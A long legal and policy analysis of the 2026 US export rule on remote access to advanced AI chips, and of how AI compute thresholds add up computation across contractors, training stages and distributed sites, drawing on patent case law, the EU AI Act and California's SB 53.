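*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule, so it applied at once and BIS takes comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Because of an executive order on terminology, it uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". "Advanced SI semiconductors" are advanced AI chips, and the term does not limit the rule to systems more capable than people.

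The main provision is a new section of the regulations, § 744.24. It requires a licence when all of the following are true:

1. Someone exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced AI chip, a server containing one, or related software or technology.
2. That person has "knowledge" that the item is going to a data centre that will provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a certain kind of company.
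3. The company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
4. The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one data centre or across "linked data centers".

Under the rule, BIS still regulates the movement and use of chips, but it has made remote access by certain customers a reason to require a licence. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, which is a fair description of its purpose but broader than what BIS did. If nobody exports or transfers a chip, § 744.24 does not apply. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

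Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a supplier deliberately ignores the facts. The new rule also obliges data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. A supplier therefore takes a serious risk if it never asks who will rent the chips. It has a much better defence if it asked and checked the documents but was convincingly deceived.

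The words "directly or indirectly" and "to or for" prevent a Chinese company from avoiding the controls by using a contractor. Suppose that country A in the running example is China, and the contractor in C is a local firm with no Chinese owners. The contractor rents 25,000 H100 chips for the reinforcement learning, about 33 times the threshold. Being headquartered in C does not exempt the contractor, because it uses the computing power for the developer in A. BIS therefore judges the arrangement by the developer rather than the contractor, a choice that the customer rule in the opening table left open.

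The rule also covers chips that change use after export. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. Although the exporter did nothing wrong and the chips have not moved, the change of use is an in-country transfer, so the data centre needs a licence before it takes on the new customer. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. A company that knows of the prohibited use also cannot rely on the usual exception for foreign products with only a small amount of American content.

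The table applies § 744.24 to several arrangements. Each involves 2,000 H100s unless it states otherwise, and everyone involved knows the facts.

| Arrangement | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|
| A data centre in Japan rents the chips to a company in Shanghai | Yes |
| It rents them to the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes, because of the parent's headquarters |
| It rents 500 chips to the Shanghai company, which rents no others | No, because they are below the threshold |
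| It rents the chips to the Shanghai company to rank videos for users | No, because recommender systems are exempt |
| It uses the chips to answer its own customers' questions with a Chinese model whose weights are public | Probably not, because the computing power is for those customers |
| A data centre in Virginia rents the chips to the Shanghai company | No, because nobody exports or transfers them abroad |

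BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in online shops or posts on social media, because it considers them a smaller threat to national security. This spares a large part of Chinese companies' ordinary business abroad, but the exempt chips can also do other work. If a video service switched 2,000 of them to training a language model, it would need a licence, though the data centre's operator might not notice.

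Data centres that already served Chinese customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This threatens operators that plan to buy newer chips much more than those that already have all the chips they want. BIS may have other means of pressure, because the rule also contains claims about the legality of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable".

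### Five countries and a warning to the rest

The second part of the rule now requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, provided that the transactions are reported. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

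A Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence to buy chips for Malaysian hospitals, while an American operator in Malaysia does not. The US government has reason to prefer the American company because it can fine the parent and demand its records. The Malaysian operator can fairly object that the exemption gives its competitor a commercial advantage, no matter how carefully the Malaysian operator checks its own customers.

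BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider responding with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status under American export rules. People and companies involved could be added to the Entity List, which names parties that cannot be supplied without a licence. A data centre's owner answers first to the government of the country where it is located, and the warning gives that government a reason to help enforce the American controls.

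A third part of the rule tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make when a designer orders advanced chips. Without it, a Chinese company that could not rent Nvidia's chips might have had its own designs made in a third country.

### What 12 million TPP can do

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Perkins Coie's figure of 790 million TPP for roughly 50,000 chips works out to the same TPP per chip. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

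The calculation also works without specifying the type of chip. Dividing a TPP of 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at this limit would perform 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. It would take about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act, and ten and a half years to reach 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. At 35%, the upper rate that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining, these times rise to over 14 months and about 12 years. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut the times by up to half, because the chips could work up to twice as fast at the same TPP.

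The rule therefore makes it impractical to train a leading model abroad without a licence. Both cases reported in the Wall Street Journal exceeded the threshold. The 2,400 chips in Malaysia would be about three times the threshold if they were H100s, and the Blackwell chips in Jakarta would be about seven times.

Much useful training fits below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. A cluster of 760 chips could supply that in five months. V3 is an old model by late 2026, but a developer could use the same chips to fine-tune a newer one. The threshold also limits only the number of chips a company uses at once, so a Chinese company would need a licence to use 10,000 H100s for a week but not to keep 750 busy for years.

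Unlike the compute thresholds in the AI laws of the EU, California, New York and South Korea, the rule also covers inference. BIS justifies it by the danger of "training or running" advanced models, and § 744.24 counts chips whichever they are used for. Its effect on inference depends on the size of the service. A dense model of 500 billion parameters, like the one in the running example, needs about 10^12 operations per token. If the chips achieved 10% of their peak speed, which is plausible for inference, a cluster at the threshold would produce 75,000 tokens a second, or about 6.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens a day. A Chinese company could therefore serve a small country from abroad without a licence, but would need one to serve a large market with a popular product.

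### The cost to customers who are not Chinese

Companies in the chip trade reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis puts the total cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

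These figures are early, and some of the caution may come from the Megaspeed investigation, which began before the rule. But the reports fit the way the rule works. A bank can refuse a loan without proof that the borrower will break the law, so lenders and suppliers can enforce the rule before BIS opens a case. They may also enforce it too broadly. A Thai university with no Chinese users could lose its servers because its supplier prefers to avoid the whole country.

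The US government answers that the restrictions are selective. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications for the data-centre licence case by case, exempts recommender systems and does not restrict small rentals. In a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it promises continued support for the worldwide use of American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" and presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

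That is a good defence of the headquarters test. If a company in Shanghai needs a licence to own 2,000 chips in Japan, there is little reason to let it rent them without one. The argument is weaker for the rule on five countries, which applies to customers with no connection to China. Whether that rule is reasonable depends on how quickly BIS grants those customers licences.

### Whether BIS had the power

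BIS issued 132 pages of rules without asking for comments first. CyberScoop reports that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows this and also exempts BIS's decisions from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council ordered the rule and wrote its text. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS now has to interpret and enforce a text that others drafted, though this does not make the rule invalid.

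A challenger might argue that Congress never gave BIS power over remote access. In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and he told Congress that the existing controls did not apply. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. The challenger would say that the House had no reason to pass the bill if the law already covered remote access.

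BIS has a fairly strong reply. Courts give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, and the rule regulates exports, reexports and transfers, which the 2018 act plainly covers. The presumption against extraterritoriality also does little to help a challenger, because the act covers reexports, which by definition take place abroad. The challenger's argument is stronger where a data centre changes customers without moving or selling a chip. Lawler's bill would remove this doubt. Because it covers access itself, it could also reach Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

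Foreign courts may be less willing to apply American export law. In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. A Dutch court ordered one of them, the Dutch company Sensor, to deliver its goods anyway, because it did not accept that American law governed the sale. A Malaysian court could take the same view of a contract between a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese tenant. Even then, the United States can refuse the data centre its next shipment of chips, which may cost the operator more than losing one tenant.

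### How Chinese companies could respond

A company can try to conceal its identity by renting through a firm whose Chinese owner does not appear in any register, or by dividing its orders among suppliers that do not know about each other. The supplier's duty to investigate makes this riskier, but suppliers earn money from the customers they are supposed to turn away. It is also harder for BIS to check who logs in to a server in Johor than to check a shipment at a border. Senators have proposed requiring the Commerce Department to track where AI chips are, which would help against smuggling but would not identify the person using a chip over a network.

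AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad, the reverse of the usual relocation. The rule restricts Chinese companies that run large services on American chips in other countries. But a developer can lawfully publish its weights and leave the inference to foreign companies, which can run the model for their own customers without a licence under § 744.24. The developer would lose control of the service and some of the income, but its model would still spread, and any risks from the model's abilities would be no lower.

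Training in China requires chips in China, whether made there, imported under license or smuggled in. The rule therefore delays Chinese developers to the extent that those chips are scarce or worse than the ones they could have rented.

### A lever that depends on American chips

The American controls constrain a data centre in Malaysia because its operator needs chips that are hard to replace. If the operator could buy equally good ones from a Chinese supplier, the headquarters test and the TPP threshold would remain in force but lose most of their effect. American law might still apply to the Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach its rules, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. But BIS cannot withhold chips it does not control, and an American export ban would be little threat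 to an operator that buys only from Huawei.

Nvidia has long argued that export controls speed up this change by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The November 2026 rule adds customers outside China to that market, since an operator in Jakarta that cannot get a licence now has a reason to consider Huawei. Supporters of the controls reply that China wants to replace American chips in any case, and that a shortage of manufacturing equipment is holding it back. One of the Senate bills described by ABC News would make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. If those restrictions hold, the controls on chips will remain useful for longer.

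Both arguments may be right, but for different periods. Strict controls withhold the most computing power while Chinese chips are scarce, but they also give buyers the strongest reason to look for alternatives. A safety regulator should therefore not rely on export controls to enforce a duty that must last for decades.

Few countries could copy the American approach. The Netherlands and Taiwan make equipment or chips that AI developers need, and might attach conditions to them. If country A in the running example neither designs chips nor makes anything essential to producing them, the operator of a data centre in B has no reason to obey A's export rules. A would have to rely on its power over its own companies and market.

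## Computation divided among several companies or sites

In the running example, the pretraining in country B takes 7 × 10^25 FLOP and the contractor's reinforcement learning in C takes 5 × 10^25. Neither amount reaches 10^26, the threshold in California, New York and South Korea, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26. Whether the developer in A has passed the threshold therefore depends on whether the law treats the contractor's work as the developer's own. Under the November 2026 export rule, the answer for rented chips depends on whom the computing power is for. Most laws on AI models are less explicit. American patent courts have a longer record on the question, because companies often split the steps of a patented method between them.

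### A step left to the customer

A website with large files, such as videos, loads slowly if every visitor has to fetch them from one distant server. A content delivery network keeps copies on many servers and sends each visitor the copy from a server nearby. Akamai had an exclusive licence to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's patent on a method of doing this. One step was "tagging", in which someone marks the parts of the website that the network should store.

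Limelight, a competitor, performed most of the steps itself but required its customers to do their own tagging. A jury found infringement and awarded more than $40 million. The trial judge then set the verdict aside because of a new Federal Circuit decision, *Muniauction v. Thomson* (2008). Under that decision, a company infringes a method claim only if it performs every step or controls whoever performs the rest. Limelight told its customers how to tag, but the judge did not consider that control.

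In Akamai's case, the Federal Circuit held in 2012 that a company could be liable for inducing infringement, meaning encouraging others to infringe, even if no single party was liable for the infringement itself. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Limelight v. Akamai* (2014). Justice Alito reasoned that nobody can induce an infringement that never took place. If inducement did not require a complete infringement, he saw no principled way to excuse a company that paid someone to perform one step of a twelve-step process when nobody performed the other eleven. He also compared the case to *Deepsouth*, where assembling the shrimp machines would have infringed the patents only if done in the United States.

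Akamai's side relied on an analogy with pollution. If several factories each release a negligible amount of waste into a stream and the combined waste does damage, a court can hold all of them liable. The Supreme Court replied that the factories have together harmed something the law protects, whereas a patent owner has no right to anything less than the whole method.

That is a good answer for patents, but a compute threshold is more like the stream. A legislature regulates a large model because of what the model can do, which depends on the total computation and not on how many companies supplied it. Courts' reluctance to add up the steps of a method therefore gives a regulator little reason not to add up the stages of training.

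### Whose steps count as whose

The Supreme Court acknowledged that companies might divide a method to evade a patent. It blamed *Muniauction* for this and left the Federal Circuit free to reconsider that decision. The Federal Circuit's *Akamai Technologies, Inc. v. Limelight Networks, Inc* (2015), a unanimous ruling by the full court, did so. A company now answers for steps that someone else performs in any of these situations:

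- The company acts through an agent, or has a contract under which the other party performs the steps.
- The company makes a benefit, or taking part in an activity, conditional on performing the steps, and sets how or when the other party performs them.
- The parties form a joint enterprise, which requires an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose and an equal say in running the enterprise.

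Limelight lost because of the conditions it set for customers. Its standard contract made them responsible for tagging, so they had to do it to get the service. In a welcome letter, Limelight told the customer that one of its managers would lead the set-up, and provided a hostname to build into the customer's web pages. Limelight also supplied step-by-step instructions, and its engineers helped with installation and tested the result. The Federal Circuit concluded that customers did not "merely take Limelight's guidance and act independently", and restored the jury's verdict.

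This closes most of the gap that *Muniauction* had left, since a company that sells an online service usually has to tell its customers what to do. But the test is hard to apply in advance, because nearly every service has terms and instructions, and the court left juries to decide when these amount to direction or control.

The contractor in C does the reinforcement learning under a contract with the developer, so its work is easier to attribute to the developer than the customers' work was to attribute to Limelight. If both stages took place in the United States and a patent covered a training method that combined them, the developer would be responsible for both.

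But attributing a step to another party doesn't change where it was performed. In an earlier example, a single party was responsible for every step of a patented AI service that drafts several answers to a question, scores them and displays the best one. In the table, someone else may be responsible for the scoring. The provider is still responsible for all the other steps, which take place in the United States.

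| Who scores the answers | Scoring in the US | Scoring in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | Infringement of the method claim | No infringement |
| A contractor that the provider pays | Infringement, because the contractor's step counts as the provider's | No infringement, because the step still takes place abroad |
| An independent company that the provider does not direct | No infringement | No infringement |

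The all-steps rule from *NTP* determines the results in the right-hand column, regardless of who does the scoring. German courts apply attribution more broadly, since under the Düsseldorf approach a step performed abroad can count as the defendant's own act in Germany. A regulator that borrows the American test has to add the words "in any country", or its rule will cover work done by contractors but not work done abroad.

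### Who uses a system that two companies run

For a system claim, the court looks for the party that uses the whole system. The Federal Circuit's *Centillion Data Systems v. Qwest Communications International* (2011) concerned a patent on a system for delivering electronic phone bills. The phone company's computers stored call records, produced summary reports and sent them out, and the customer's personal computer then analysed the data. Qwest, a phone company, ran the company's part of the system and offered its customers software for the analysis.

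The trial judge had ruled that nobody used the system, because neither Qwest nor any customer controlled all of it. The Federal Circuit disagreed, applying the control and benefit test from *NTP*, which had concerned where a system was used, to decide who the user was. Control meant the ability to put the whole system into service, not physical possession of every part. A customer who requested a report set Qwest's computers to work and received the result, and so used the entire system. So did a customer who signed up once and then received a report every month.

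Qwest itself did not use the system, because it never put the customers' computers into service. Supplying software for a customer to install did not count as use.

Qwest might still be liable. Since the customer may be an infringer, the patent owner can accuse the provider of inducing the infringement, which was impossible in *Akamai* as long as nobody had performed the whole method. But the patent owner must prove that the provider knew about the patent. In *CloudofChange v. NCR*, a case about online software for shop tills, the patent owner had abandoned inducement and every other theory except that NCR itself used the system. The Federal Circuit (2024) ruled against CloudofChange because the shops were the users.

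Under *Centillion*, someone who sends a question to a chatbot probably uses the whole system, even if one company runs the model, another runs the search tool and a third owns the servers. This helps a patent owner who wants to locate the use in the United States, but it could make a safety rule harder to enforce. If a statute places a duty on whoever "uses an AI system", a company that runs the servers could argue that the duty belongs to its customers. A statute meant to bind the model's operator should name the operator.

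### When it does not matter who did the work

Under American law, importing a product can infringe a process patent even if no single company performed or was responsible for every step. Syngenta owned a patent on a two-step process for making azoxystrobin, a fungicide. Willowood's American company imported azoxystrobin made in China using both steps. But Willowood won on that patent at trial, because the jury found that Syngenta had not proved that one company had performed both steps or was responsible for them.

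The Federal Circuit's 2019 decision in *Syngenta Crop Protection, LLC v. Willowood, LLC* reversed that ruling for the American importer. Under section 271(g), the wrongful act is importing, selling or using the product, so the number of companies that took part in the process abroad doesn't matter. The court added that Congress knew patent owners struggle to find out how a foreign factory makes its goods, and was unlikely to have also required them to prove who performed each step. Willowood's Chinese company was not liable, because it had transferred ownership of the goods before they reached the United States.

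*Syngenta* is a useful example for a regulator, although it does not help the owner of a training patent when the developer downloads the weights. If a duty attaches to the finished model and to the company that sells it, the regulator needs to establish only the total computation, not how the companies behind the model divided it.

### How the AI rules add up the stages

The EU's rules on models come closest to this. The systemic-risk duties depend on whether cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* notes. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count toward that total. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run, and considers any later work on it by the provider, or on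 the provider's behalf, part of the same model.

Both stages in the example therefore count towards the developer's total. Each exceeds the current threshold on its own, so adding them would matter only if the Commission raised it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it changes the original significantly. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick adds that the new provider's duties cover only the modification, and that the test doesn't apply to changes the original provider makes.

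A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models, and that those making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". If the modifier does not know how much compute went into the original, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other models. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives 10^23 FLOP as the level above which a model that can generate language or images counts as general-purpose.

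Suppose the company in C is a licensee rather than a contractor. It adds its own reinforcement learning to the pretrained model and sells the result in the EU under its own name. The company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 71% of the original compute. This exceeds the one-third threshold of about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company becomes the provider of the modified model.

California's SB 53 also counts computing power used after the original training run. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* likewise describes the total as cumulative. The finished model in the example is therefore a frontier model. It is less clear whether anyone is a frontier developer. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier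 AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the first part of the definition, which covers a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The statute also requires that this person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold.

The developer could argue that it used no more than 7 × 10^25 operations, because the contractor used the rest. The better reading is that a developer uses the computation it orders and pays for. Leading developers often rent their chips, so the statute can hardly be limited to computation on a company's own machines. A contractor that also supplies the engineers is not very different from a data centre that supplies only the chips. A California court would not have to follow *Akamai*, but the first ground in that case, a contract to perform the steps, supports the same reading.

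The argument is much harder to answer if the company in C works independently. The model's training has taken more than 10^26 operations in total, but the first company used 7 × 10^25 and the second used 5 × 10^25. A regulator could reply that the second company knowingly built on the first run and so used its computation. That is a loose reading of "used", since the first run had finished before the second company was involved.

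SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount of compute rather than a fraction. According to a California Assembly committee paper, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a "covered model" with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. A fixed amount is easier to apply because the company doing the fine-tuning needs to know only its own compute. But the clause would have applied only if the original model was large enough to be covered. The pretrained model in the example is too small, so the clause would not have covered the company in C, even though its own stage exceeded the threshold.

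The table compares the rules for the two versions of the example. For the export rule, the customer is assumed to be headquartered in China.

| Rule | What it adds up | The company in C is a contractor | The company in C is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | All stages by or for the provider | The developer is the provider of a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | The company in C is the provider of the modified model |
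| SB 53 | The original run and later modifications | The developer is probably a frontier developer | The model is large enough, but perhaps neither company is a frontier developer |
| November 2026 export rule | Chips at one data centre or at linked ones, not stages | Each stage exceeds the limit on its own | The rule looks at each company's own headquarters |

### Data centres that count as one

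The export rule's limit of about 760 H100 chips applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster explains that sites are linked, including digitally, if their network lets them pool capacity, spread work among themselves and copy data "as a unified whole". Under the American duty to report large clusters, which lapsed in 2025, only chips in the same data centre were counted together.

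Some sites plainly meet this description. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over 12 strands of optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. If each site rented 500 H100s to the same company in Shanghai, only the combined total would exceed the limit.

At the other extreme, one transfer of a file of weights between B and C after three months is not enough to link the two sites in the running example. The result is the same whether or not they are linked, because each site alone is far above the limit.

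A large cloud company may move work among dozens of sites around the world as demand changes, and its whole network could count as one data centre. Morrison Foerster's summary also refers to computing power for "companies" in the plural. If the summary reflects the rule accurately, two unrelated Chinese customers who each rent 500 chips from the same operator might together exceed the limit. The firm advises operators to consider keeping computing power for customers from China and the other listed countries separate from the rest, and identifies how computing power is added up as a key subject for comments to BIS.

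The definition also leaves unclear who has to create the link. It fits an operator that connects its own buildings, but it fits less well when a customer rents chips from unrelated operators and uses its own software to make the machines work together. BIS could resolve this by counting all chips that work on the same job for the same customer. An operator should then be liable only for what it knew or could have found out by asking, because it cannot see what its customer rents elsewhere.

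### Training across distant sites

Distributed training here means running one training job at several sites. In the simplest form, every site holds a full copy of the weights and works on different data. After each step, the sites exchange their calculated adjustments to the weights, average them and apply the result, so that all copies stay identical. This is difficult because the sites must send each other a large amount of data at every step.

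Suppose the pretraining in B takes place at two sites with half the chips each. The model has 500 billion parameters and trains on 23 trillion tokens. If each step covers 50 million tokens, the run takes 460,000 steps, or about one every 18 seconds for 94 days. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send the other a terabyte at every step. That requires a connection of at least 450 gigabits a second in each direction.

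Large companies can build such connections. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Companies do this mainly for physical rather than legal reasons. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of more than 100,000 chips that need more power and cooling than a single data centre can supply, and networking companies that are developing equipment to join sites in different regions.

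Sites can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests on small models, eight groups of chips did as well as with constant exchanges while communicating 500 times less. If the two sites in B combined their changes every 500 steps, they would have almost two and a half hours to send each terabyte, and a one-gigabit line would be just fast enough. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse, especially with many sites.

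Public projects have divided training among distant machines over ordinary internet connections. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on machines around the world. Contributors ran the model to generate attempts at problems, which needs little communication, while a central group of chips updated the weights. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters, was pretrained entirely over such connections, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers reported that the chips spent more than 90% of the time computing and the rest waiting for data to be exchanged.

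By the formula for dense models, that run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and about 1/250 of the total in the running example. Public runs over the internet, unlike private runs over dedicated fibre, therefore still use far less computation than training the models these laws cover.

### Whether this undoes compute thresholds

Regulators chose to regulate compute partly because large clusters are easy to find. A site that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, and its owner can confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long. But if a developer splits a run evenly among ten sites in six countries, each owner sees a tenth of it and each government a fraction. A rule that applies only above a certain cluster size may then cover none of the sites.

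However, most of the thresholds now in force do not depend on clusters. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP passes California's threshold whether its chips were at one site or fifty. Dividing the run also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and usually uses them less efficiently. Some company still has to pay for the chips, choose the data, set the schedule and keep the weights, and a law can place the duty on that company.

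The second argument is legally stronger. Distributed training seriously weakens rules that count chips at a single site, but has little effect on rules that count the total computation used for a model. The first argument still holds as a point about evidence, because the total is of little use to a regulator who can learn it only from the developer.

Open projects are a harder case because nobody may seem to be in charge. If hundreds of contributors lend their machines to one run, each performs a small part of it. They would probably not be a joint enterprise under *Akamai*, because they don't have an equal say in how the project works. But if the organisers pay only contributors who complete assigned tasks in a set way and by a set time, their role is close to Limelight's with its customers. A regulator could then use the reasoning in *Akamai* to treat the whole run as the organisers' own.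 That reasoning would not apply to a project with no organiser, though someone usually writes the software and decides which data to use.

### Drafting a total that holds together

If a rule counts the computation of each company, stage or site separately, companies can avoid a duty by dividing the work. The remedy is to total the computation for each model and to specify separately who is responsible for it. Country A's rule might count "all computation that contributed to the model's weights, at any stage, at any site, in any country and by any person".

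That definition is too wide unless the rule also limits who owes the duty. A student who spends an afternoon fine-tuning the finished model in the example also ends up with a model above 10^26 FLOP. The EU's one-third test excludes the student, but it allows larger modifications as models grow. A third of 1.2 × 10^26 is 4 × 10^25, so a company could add 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP to that model without meeting the test, although this is nearly four times the EU's threshold for a new model with systemic risk. A better test would use a fraction of the original computation or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. If A chose a third of the original or 10^25 FLOP, a company that added 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP would owe the duty and the student would not.

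A compute threshold is only a rough measure of danger. For example, fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training can take very little compute. If A is worried about this, it should regulate that fine-tuning directly rather than lower the threshold to cover it.

The rule should next say when one company's computation counts as another's. It could borrow from *Akamai* and attribute to a developer any computation that others perform under a contract with the developer or on its instructions. If the companies are independent, the duty could fall on the one whose contribution takes the total past the threshold, which in the second version of the example is the company in C.

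This company can do the addition only if it knows the first figure. A could therefore require anyone who supplies weights for further training to state the compute used so far. The statement would also help an honest company check whether it is near the threshold. A could not enforce this requirement on a supplier outside its reach, so the rule needs a fallback, such as an estimate from the number of parameters and tokens. If those numbers are also secret, A could use a fixed figure, as the Commission does.

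A legislature might also prohibit splitting a training run to evade the rules. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. A similar clause for training would discourage the crudest arrangements, but it would be difficult to enforce because developers also have good reasons to divide a run, such as the shortage of power that Shilov describes. A wide definition of the total is more reliable because it applies whatever the company's motive.

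### What a total still leaves out

Adding up the computation at every stage and site still misses some sources of a model's capability, such as distillation from another company's model. Suppose a company trains a student model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Of those tokens, 100 billion are answers bought from a teacher, the finished model in the running example. Generating them took about 10^23 FLOP, which should also count because Recital 111 of the EU AI Act mentions synthetic data. The total is still under a third of the EU's threshold. The recital's list does not include the training of the teacher, which took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

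Adding a teacher model's training compute to the total for a model distilled from it would be a mistake in most cases. The web is full of text from chatbots, so nearly every new model learns something from older ones, and a company that buys answers rarely knows how much compute went into the model that generated them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. This is simpler, though the company still has to know whether the teacher was a frontier model.

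The other large omission from a training total is inference. If the finished model in the running example gave a billion 1,000-token answers a day, it would use as much computation in four months as its entire training did. The total also leaves out the extra inference that developers use to get better answers from the same weights, unless they later train on those answers.

A cumulative total would be a poor measure here, because a harmless but popular service would eventually pass any threshold. The amount of computation one customer devotes to one task would be a better measure of the risk. A limit on the chips in use at one time, like the one in the export rule, is a rough version of that measure. It has the same weakness as the older rules on clusters, because a customer may buy from several providers, each of which would know only its own share.

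## Proving where a computation ran and enforcing against a company abroad

A regulator whose rule covers computation abroad still has to prove what a developer did there and then make the developer comply. Both are difficult because the records and the money may be in another country.

### The burden of proof

Whoever brings a claim normally has to prove it. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any training happened in Britain. A developer knows where its chips were and how long they ran, but it has little reason to volunteer this information.

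For imported goods, American patent law can shift the burden of proof from the owner of a process patent to the company accused of infringing it. Under section 295 of the patent statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *35 USC 295*, the owner must show a "substantial likelihood" that the maker used the patented process, and must have made a reasonable but unsuccessful effort to find out which process was used. The court then presumes that the maker used the patented process unless the accused company proves otherwise.

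JD Supra describes a case in which a judge shifted the burden in this way. The patent covered a process that used a certain range of catalyst quantities. A finished chemical may reveal little about how much catalyst was used to make it, just as a file of model weights does not show how long the chips ran.

Such orders are rare. IPWatchdog's *Section 295’s Potent but Overlooked Remedy in Process Patent Cases* (2020) counted only 47 decisions citing the provision in the more than thirty years since Congress enacted it. The second condition is probably part of the reason. American litigants can demand each other's documents, and a patent owner who obtains them can no longer claim to have been unable to find out which process was used. Kagan reports in *Court’s First Impression* that the Federal Circuit also cited section 295 in support of its decision in *Syngenta*, the fungicide case.

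The owner of a patent on a training method cannot use the presumption in section 295 against a company that downloads the weights, because under *Bayer* the download is not a product. The presumption also concerns how a product was made, not where it was made.

### Presuming that a model is over the threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds a threshold, but it does not presume that the threshold was exceeded. A legislature could add that second presumption, modelled on section 295, for cases where the model probably passed the threshold and the developer refused to hand over its records.

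Suppose country A's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has published weights that take up one terabyte. At two bytes per parameter, the model has 500 billion parameters. Under the formula for dense models, its training passes 10^25 FLOP once the data exceed about 3.3 trillion tokens. Meta had already used about 15 trillion tokens for a model with 405 billion parameters in 2024, so the developer's model is very likely to be over the threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, training would have to use about 33 trillion tokens to reach it, and the regulator would want more evidence than the size of the file.

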